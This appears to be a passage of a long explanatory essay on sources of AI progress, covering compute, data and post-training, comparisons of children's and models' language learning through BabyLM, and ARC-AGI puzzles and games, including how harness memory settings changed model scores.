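METR's investigation of Anthropic gives automation a bigger role. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different companies and the index of broad capabilities METR used for Anthropic also picks up the effects of post-training.

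Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently, so the division affects the score. Suppose two equally good models each have a total surprise of 60 over the same 300-character passage. If one divides the passage into 75 tokens and the other into 60, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference.

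In 2024, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer method tends to use fewer tokens, which would make the later models look slightly worse than they were unless OpenAI corrected for the change. This could help explain the flat years. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 if the models before and after it both use the newer method. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, divided into tokens the same way, and reported 0.819, which at least allows a fair comparison between the two companies.

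The test data is a more serious problem. OpenAI admits that there is little of it, and all of it is code from one company. A newer model might do better because its training included more code in a similar style, even if it has not improved as much at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of this kind. If so, the curve should bend less on other data, which OpenAI or anyone else with access to the models could check.

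Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't prove that lower log-perplexity caused the new abilities. Between 2022 and 2026, companies also improved post-training, gave models better tools and let them calculate for longer before answering, all at about the same time. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

### Hardware and data

The training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 16,000-fold over six years. Faster chips account for only a small part of that. If the calculation chips deliver per dollar doubles every two years, it grows eightfold in six. Companies had to get the other 2,000-fold mostly by spending more money, on more chips and longer training runs, but also by using the chips more efficiently.

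Researchers compare computing with other sources of progress by measuring how much less compute a newer training recipe needs to reach the same result. If a test score that would have taken 10^20 FLOP with the recipes of 2019 takes 10^19 with those of 2025, the newer recipes count as ten times as efficient.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to find out whether such gains come from better data or better models. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and gave each model ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP of training, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain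 is about 44-fold.

The 2019 training text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people compiling public datasets were copying much more of the web and using trained programs to pick out the pages that improve a model. They learned which pages helped largely by trying different selections and measuring the results. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this kind of work well.

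Compute grew by about 4.2 tenfold steps in six years, while better data and recipes together were equivalent to about 1.6 steps. These figures don't establish that compute deserves nearly three-quarters of the credit, because Patel and Han's largest training runs were about two million times smaller than GPT-4's. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of it. At the scale companies use, the gains from data could therefore be smaller and the gains from better models larger.

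### Methods that need scale

Patel and Han also warn against treating model design as unimportant. They think it contributed mainly by making enormous training runs possible. As networks grow, the corrections to their weights can grow uncontrollably or shrink to nothing, the chips can run out of memory, and training can become too slow to be practical. An improvement that prevents these failures adds almost nothing to a small run that would have worked anyway, but it determines whether a large run produces a model.

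Tom Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its weights for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of just 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Real measurements show something similar. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that estimate by removing one improvement at a time from small models. Their experiments and results from other studies accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. They found much of the rest by comparing models of increasing size. The transformer, the network design behind current language models,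 has a growing advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, as compute increases. An LSTM reads text in order and compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer's calculation for each token can draw directly on any earlier token in its context window.

Many smaller inventions matter much less. According to the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach's team found that five well-known refinements, including a better way of dividing text into tokens, together gave a gain of less than 1.5-fold. The essay puts the gain from mixture of experts at about twofold, or perhaps threefold for the best version.

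The scaling law itself led to one of the more useful improvements. Kaplan's 2020 results suggested that a company with more compute should use most of it for a larger model. In line with this advice, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. In the corrected formula, GPT-3's numbers give a log-perplexity of 2.009. Using the same compute for a model with 51 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens gives 1.992. The difference is small, but the balanced version could have matched GPT-3's score with about 40% less compute, a large saving on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the old advice, the imbalance would have grown with the size of the run.

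The gains from compute and methods therefore multiply each other, so how much credit each deserves depends on the scale at which one measures. The transformer would have improved results only modestly on 2012's computers, and 2012's methods would have wasted most of the power of today's computers.

### What happens after pretraining

Language models can improve a lot without better pretraining, as they did during the flat years in OpenAI's curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict OpenAI's code about equally well, but GPT-5, released between them, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

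Most of that gain probably came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. Log-perplexity captures none of this gain. As Mint reports, Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. Reasoning at length resembles AlphaGo Zero's use of search, which made the same network a far stronger player.

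Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier that year. Epoch thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI could get more improvement at the time from extra post-training of a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. So the better model used less training compute, which is evidence against the view that progress consists only of adding processing power.

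Compute still matters. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model attempts each problem many times, and reasoning at length needs a lot too. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary, since companies would soon run out of easy gains from post-training and need larger runs again. The fall in log-perplexity from early 2026 suggests that OpenAI returned to pretraining in earnest.

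### What engineers had to understand

Language models have become much more capable without a theory of how people think, although the sceptics say more processing power can't produce intelligence without one. The models' makers had to learn how to keep large networks stable during training, how to balance a model's size against its data, which text to keep and what to reward. Engineers gained most of this knowledge about learning machines by running experiments on computers.

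Research on minds did help start the field. Neural networks began in the 1940s as simplified models of nerve cells, and reinforcement learning borrowed ideas from psychologists who studied how animals learn from rewards. This research gave engineers rough ideas of what to try, but not the detailed account of human thought that Arthur Samuel believed a builder would need.

Sutton himself is a well-known critic of language models. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their actions. A model that only predicts text gets no feedback on whether its advice would have worked. He also doubted that language models were a good example of his bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on the human knowledge in their training text, and he warned in his essay against relying on such knowledge.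 He expects that they will eventually run short of text and that systems that can gather unlimited data from experience will surpass them.

Some evidence supports this. The public web is growing much more slowly than training runs, and companies can improve their selection from a fixed body of text only up to a point. Patel and Han say that pretraining could stall if text written by models is a poor substitute for text written by people. They have no particular reason to expect this, but they didn't test it.

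Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton's objection, because a model that attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers is learning from consequences. AlphaGo also moved from imitation to practice, and its successor used no human games. Nobody has repeated that last step with language. A model that had seen no human text would have no language in which to attempt a problem. This kind of training is also easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Advice on a marriage or a business plan can't be checked this way, and a model's weights usually stay the same after release, however its advice turns out.

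## Children and machines learning language

Children learn language from far fewer words than AI models, which need so much text that AI companies worry about running short. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child can acquire language from under 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse than people on many tests. The old saying's claim that people learn more from less is easiest to check for language, because we can count the words that children and models learn from.

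### Counting the words

A child who takes in 100 million words by age 13 averages about 21,000 a day, which is near the top of the usual estimates. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reports about 36 trillion for Qwen3. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish figures for their current models. The table counts each token as three-quarters of a word, a rule of thumb for English.

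| Model | Training tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of a child's 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

The ratio that Warstadt and colleagues give fits GPT-3, but the gap between the amount of text a model trains on and the amount of language a child hears has since grown about a hundredfold. A child would need 3.5 million years to hear Qwen3's training text at the pace children normally hear language.

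These ratios are a little unfair because much of Qwen3's text is computer code or in languages other than English. No 13-year-old can write software, summarise a contract and translate between dozens of languages, and Qwen3 must have needed some of the extra text to learn these skills. A fairer test is to train a machine on about as many words as a child encounters and measure how well it learns the language.

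### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have run a yearly contest, BabyLM, that does this. Entrants may train a model on 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules, which allow a model to be trained on its text about ten times and add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants can choose their own text. In the standard English collection, about 28 million words come from conversations with children, and the rest come from children's books, film subtitles, other dialogue and a simplified Wikipedia.

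The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. When the test came out in 2020, individual people agreed with its answers about 89% of the time.

A network with no built-in grammar can learn a good deal of English grammar from a child's supply of words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the Strict track was 80.75% on 6 May 2026, with the contest still running. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading Strict-Small entries from September, which scored between 67% and 73%. In the 2025 round, some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*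 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

The small models are much weaker at using language. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten Strict-Small entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored between 17% and 29% on keeping track of where things are after somebody moves them. In 2025 every model fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Another test that year covered the unspoken rules of conversation, such as saying neither too little nor too much. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse on it than children.

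Children and models may also learn in different orders. Charpentier and colleagues describe a comparison in which children started using "a" before "the", while models mastered "the" first.

Entrants have most often tried to imitate a parent by starting with simple sentences and working up to hard ones, but this has not reliably helped. Choosing examples by their effect on the model works better, and so does changing the training task. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. A 2025 winner hides a word more often if the model predicts it poorly. Progress has been uneven, and no new Strict entry in 2025 beat GPT-BERT, which scored 63.0 on the language tasks against 58.4 for the best newcomer. The leading Strict-Small entry of September 2026 was less than half a point ahead of its nearest outside rival. Yang and colleagues report that an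 AI system did the research behind that entry autonomously.

### Child-sized data without a child-sized brain

BabyLM limits the number of words a model trains on but not the amount of computation. Training the Strict version of GPT-BERT took about 10^18 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or roughly 350,000 times as much. Perhaps the small models fall short partly because they do too little computation on each word.

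There is some evidence that more compute would help, but only up to a point. In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute did better. The organisers then capped the number of passes through the text, and in 2025 they saw no strong relationship between compute and performance in either the Strict or the Strict-Small track. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University tested the idea more directly in 2025, training models on 200 million tokens to see how good they could get with unlimited compute. They estimated that using larger networks, combining several of them and strongly discouraging memorisation could match ordinary training with about a fifth of the text. That fivefold reduction is tiny compared with the gap between machines and children, which is a factor of thousands or more.

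Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that the BabyLM contest can teach us much about children. A child hears a sentence once, whereas a model may go over the same text ten times. The contest's organisers reply that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers give no evidence that people learn grammar that way. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text and none of the 2025 Strict-Small winner's. Bazin and colleagues also found that more child-like text had mixed effects on grammar scores, which is odd if the models learn as children do. Testing models by having them choose between two sentences may also overstate their ability, because a person can tell that one sentence is wrong without seeing the corrected version.

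### Words from one child's camera

Children hear words while looking at the things the words describe. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a neural network could learn from that pairing, using recordings from one child. The child, a boy called Sam, wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The team used 61 hours of the footage, about 1% of his waking life, containing 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

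The system had one network for images and another for words, and both turned their input into points in the same mathematical space. Training moved a frame closer to the utterance Sam heard at that moment and further from utterances he heard at other times. A single pairing is weak evidence, since somebody may say "ball" while Sam is looking at a cat. But over many scenes, balls are in view when Sam hears "ball" more often than cats are.

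In the main test, the researchers gave the system a word and four frames and had it pick the frame that matched. It was right 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for random guessing. CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. The child-trained system scored 35% on clean pictures of objects it had not seen, covering 64 words.

So a general learning method with no built-in rules about word meanings can learn some nouns from a small part of one child's experience. Sam learned much more. People had transcribed the speech, so the system never had to find words in a stream of sound. It went through the footage many times, but it couldn't reach for the ball or ask what it was called. It was tested on picking one picture out of four, which requires much less than using a word in conversation. Verbs such as "want" are also harder to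 match to a video frame than nouns such as "ball".

Other researchers have since used more footage. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained vision networks on up to 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. On average, the networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the BabyView project, Bria Long and colleagues collected hundreds of hours of sharper video from many families. Their models improved with more footage but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision.

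### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to treat a language model as a kind of child. She argues that large models are cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have already worked out. Children learn from other people too, but they also explore the world and build new models of how it works. If she is right, training a language model on more text would make it better at passing on existing knowledge but would not enable it to explore as children do.

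Some of her evidence comes from a toy box that lights up when somebody puts the right blocks on it. In a 2014 experiment, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed children and adults evidence that the box needed two particular blocks at once. Four-year-olds grasped this unusual rule more readily than adults, who tended to assume that a single block was enough.

In a later study, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models to choose a tool for a job when the usual tool was missing. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, they could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a round-bottomed teapot, which would work. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The models did so less often, although GPT-4, now an old model, was not far behind the children.

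The description of models as libraries fits pretraining best. It fits reinforcement learning less well, since AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and so had none to pass on. But engineers chose the game and decided what counted as winning, whereas a child with a new toy usually decides for herself what to find out.

In *The New Associationism* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that one simple process, making a guess and correcting the error, now produces fluent language, images and expert play at games. Psychologists once thought such a process was too limited to explain human abilities. If AI is a good model of human learning, he says, its success supports the view that people rely on a similar process. He leaves open whether it is a good model, because AI systems are trained on vastly more data than any person encounters and use learning procedures with no known counterpart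 in the brain.

Researchers could test Gopnik's claim by giving children and models a device that neither has encountered, letting them choose what to try, and counting the attempts each needs to work out the rule. Models that needed as few attempts as children would be doing more than passing on culture. If the models did well only when the device resembled something in their training text, that would strongly support her claim.

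### What children inherit

A common reply to the word counts is that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, whereas a new network, as Rothschild notes, begins with virtually no information about its task. On this view, we should compare a model's training with a childhood plus hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known argument that children inherit something specific to language. The sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Large models learn excellent grammar without such constraints, but they train on trillions of words, so they don't show whether a learner could do the same with as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM scores are better evidence. They suggest that much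 of English grammar can be learned without an innate grammar, though one may still be needed for what the small models get wrong.

The genome is too small to hold much specific knowledge, and evolution can't have prepared children for reading, which is only a few thousand years old. So at least part of what children inherit must be more general.

The evolution reply may explain the gap between children and machines, but the gap remains. Researchers can test the reply by building a candidate head start into a network and seeing whether it then learns more from 100 million words. Charpentier and colleagues mention one attempt, in which researchers first trained a model on artificial languages with formal rules and then adapted it by adjusting a small set of weights. This method beat ordinary training on some tests of grammar. If such a head start brought a small model up to a child's level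 in every area of language, the reply would be right about language.

### What children see and hear

Another reply is that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has received more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. The sum is easy to repeat with Moravec's figures for the reports that each retina sends to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives

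2 eyes × 1,000,000 reports × 10 times a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = about 1.2 × 10^15 reports

Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. If each signal from the eye carries one byte, the child has received about eight times as much data. If each carries one bit, an eighth of a byte, the amounts are about equal. Most of what a child sees is also repetitive, since the nursery wall looks the same from one second to the next.

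Blind children receive nothing through the optic nerve and still learn to speak fluently, sometimes after an early delay. Sight therefore can't be the reason children need so few words to learn language, though hearing, touch and other people's attention might be.

BabyLM gives the reply little support either. Its organisers invited entrants to train on captioned pictures as well as text, but Choshen and colleagues report that none of these entries beat the baseline models. That may only be because captioned pictures convey little of what a child experiences. A better experiment would hold the number of words fixed and vary everything else a learner receives, such as video, sound, and the chance to handle objects and see what happens. If richer experience let a model learn the same language from far fewer words, that would explain at least part of the gap.

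### Learning from a few examples

Some defenders of language models compare pretraining with evolution, because it happens once and a company can then copy the trained model as often as it likes. On that view, a child learning should be compared with an already trained model that is given something new. GPT-3 could already learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this in-context learning.

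Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic worked out part of the mechanism in 2022. If a text mentions an invented person, Zorvex Bantle, and the word "Zorvex" comes up again later, some parts of a transformer find what followed the earlier "Zorvex" and raise the probability of "Bantle". The network can do this with a name that wasn't in its training data because it learned in training how to copy a pattern. In larger models, similar parts can match things that are similar but not identical, which helps explain how a model given a few translated words can translate the next one.

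The most impressive example involves Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt of its Gemini 1.5 model. Google reported that the model could then translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit in tests like this came from the translated examples rather than the book's explanations of grammar. Even so, learning to translate from a book's worth of examples is not slow or wasteful. The person in the comparison also had the advantage of already knowing at least one language.

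A model needs a lot of training text before it can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson's finding that the copying mechanism appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times a child's 100 million words. The BabyLM organisers tried to test their small models with examples in the prompt but gave up because the ability was too weak. Models also don't normally retain what they learn from a prompt after the conversation ends.

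Models can fail to pick up subtler patterns, too. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models an AI researcher's earlier work and asked them to reason through a problem from that researcher's newest topic. Llama 3.1 scored 3.02 out of 5 for matching the researcher's way of framing problems when it had the earlier work, and 3.03 when it didn't. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores are only a rough guide.

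Researchers can test how much of in-context learning is really learning by making the tasks steadily less like the training text while keeping the number of examples the same. If people still do well and models don't, the examples were mostly bringing out what the models had already learned in training. François Chollet, who equates intelligence with efficient learning, designed a set of puzzles with this in mind.

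### Do models answer as people do?

A model could match a child's skill and still think quite differently. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers. Most are about common sense, such as who deserves the blame for an accident, what a speaker meant, or which way a tower of blocks will fall. The study converted every experiment into a single format to give people and models matching instructions, pictures and answer options. It then ran 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times on each question.

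For each experiment, the researchers measured how closely a model's average answers followed people's average answers, as a squared correlation. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. To find out how high a score could reasonably go, the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other, correcting for the smaller groups.

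| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for the gap. The original data might be unreliable, so they repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new answers agreed with the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models might differ from people by being cleverer, but on the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini could name the source paper for about one experiment in six, but it didn't match people any better on the papers it recognised more closely.

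Among models with published weights, those with more parameters matched people better on all three types of experiment. Once the researchers allowed for size, newer models had no clear advantage on text or images. Scaling up therefore seems to make models more human-like, but much more slowly than it raises their scores in mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that questions such as who is to blame have no answer key.

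For the same reason, a low score here doesn't always mean a worse answer. Two sensible people can disagree about blame, and a machine could be generally intelligent without sharing the average person's view. Low scores on physical reasoning are harder to explain this way, because which way a tower of blocks falls is a matter of fact. Gemini matched people least well on this topic, with average scores of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video.

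The experiments also bear on the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible learning method could produce a program that matches human behaviour even slightly better than chance. The best models do far better than chance on these experiments, though short questions from psychology laboratories are a small sample of what people do. Also, none of the 258 experiments lets participants decide what to try next based on what has just happened, an ability that Gopnik thinks children have and models lack.

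## Puzzles built to resist memorisation

A set of small video games now tests how well players decide what to try next, which those psychology experiments left out. The games come without instructions, and the people who play them have never seen them before. The games are the third in a series of tests called ARC-AGI, which François Chollet began in 2019 because he thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing.

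### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its makers can raise the score without making the machine more intelligent. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's did, or train it on more data for that task. To show how little intelligence the second method requires, he describes a program that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With unlimited practice data, the program could master any video game, but what it learned would not help it play a different one.

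One of his real examples is a program that OpenAI trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, much weaker players within days found reliable ways to win.

Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

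to a system's intelligence. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contained from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and what was enough in practice.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The other needs 1.1 and scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By this measure the first is four times as intelligent, although both are equally skilled at the task. If the makers of a third system build in the whole solution, the task's difficulty for that system is 0 and so is its score, however well it performs.

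No one can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest possible computer program for a task, which no general method can find. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests, and he accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but presents such learning as one sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable, since most people would call a wise judge intelligent without asking how long she took to learn the law.

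### Working out a rule

Each puzzle in the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge needed to what people have from birth or early infancy, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that small groups can be counted.

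In an invented puzzle of this type, every grid has a black background with two coloured shapes, and the rule removes one of them.

| | Shapes in the first grid | Shape left in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red (5 cells), blue (2 cells) | red |
| Example 2 | red (6 cells), blue (3 cells) | red |
| Example 3 | green (7 cells), red (4 cells) | green |
| Test | blue (6 cells), green (3 cells) | ? |

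The first two examples fit the rule "keep the red shape". The third doesn't, but "keep the larger shape" fits all three, so the answer is blue. A solver that had learned only which colours are usually kept would get it wrong, because blue was removed both times it appeared in the examples.

A language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. In all three examples, the surviving shape also has the higher number. A model could therefore infer the rule "keep the higher number", which fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test. People can't make this mistake because they never see the numbers.

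### OpenAI's o3 and the price of a puzzle

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests. Companies had increased training compute enormously over those four years, so the sceptics were right that more processing power was achieving very little on these puzzles. A much cruder program, which tried out combinations of hand-written operations, won a public contest in 2020 with about 20%.

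In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. (The o3 costs are estimates that ARC Prize revised a year later.)

Chollet, who wrote the analysis, said that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that "further progress is about new ideas". OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he suspected that it searched through possible chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches through moves. Once OpenAI had the new method, using 172 times as much compute cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

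OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it. ARC Prize also reported that the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview.

A system can solve many of these puzzles without an internet's worth of text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reports training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. The training data included the test puzzles' worked examples but not their answers. By his own figures, the network solved 44% of a public set, well above GPT-4o's score on the private one, but only 7% of the puzzles in the harder test that followed. This suggests that a shortage of computing power wasn't the only reason early language models struggled with the puzzles.

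### When unfamiliar puzzles become familiar

ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but solvers often have to combine several rules. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with half a minute for the first test. In May 2025 the leading models scored about 3%. The best entry in that year's public contest used a small network trained on artificial puzzles and reached 24%. By July 2026 the best commercial models scored above 90%.

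Such a fast rise could mean that the models had become much better at unfamiliar problems, or that the problems had become familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, in the foundation's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt had not mentioned ARC or said which number stood for which colour, so the model had almost certainly learned the code in training.

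A company could prepare a model for the test without seeing the secret puzzles. It could have the model invent and solve millions of similar ones, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

Knowing the colour code is different from knowing the answers, and people also get better at puzzles with practice. But practising on millions of puzzles is what Chollet meant by buying skill. A score above 90% shows that the models can solve this type of puzzle, though it is much weaker evidence that they could solve a type they had never practised.

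### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one where the player can learn the basic idea.

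ARC Prize made 135 games, published 25 and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practising on the public games gives less of an advantage.

These games come close to testing Alison Gopnik's claim that language models pass on what others have found out but don't explore as children do, although ARC Prize compared the machines with members of the public rather than children. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that the games would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

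The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level on a first attempt:

level score = (h / a)^2

Here *a* is the number of actions the machine took, and *h* is the median for the people who finished the level. If the typical successful person needed 10 actions, a machine that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. (There is a small bonus for beating the human number.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. So a machine that took twice the human number of actions on the first three levels and then got stuck would score

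(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%

This scoring is severe, so a low score can mean that a machine understood nothing or that it worked out a lot but took many actions. ARC Prize stops a machine once it has taken five times the human median number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how much thinking the machine can do between them.

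The table shows how models scored on ARC Prize's private games when they all played through the same basic software.

| Model | 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

### What the software let the models remember

The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how much it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the company thought ARC Prize's harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was.

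The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, each written as at least one character, so the record had room for only about 40 pictures, while a single level can take 50 moves.

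OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and had it summarise the record when the record grew too long (a technique called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but neither change gave Sol any information about the games.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several settings for how much the model reasons before each move:

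| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than the reasoning setting. With the better memory, Astra did well even at the lowest setting. On the Standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

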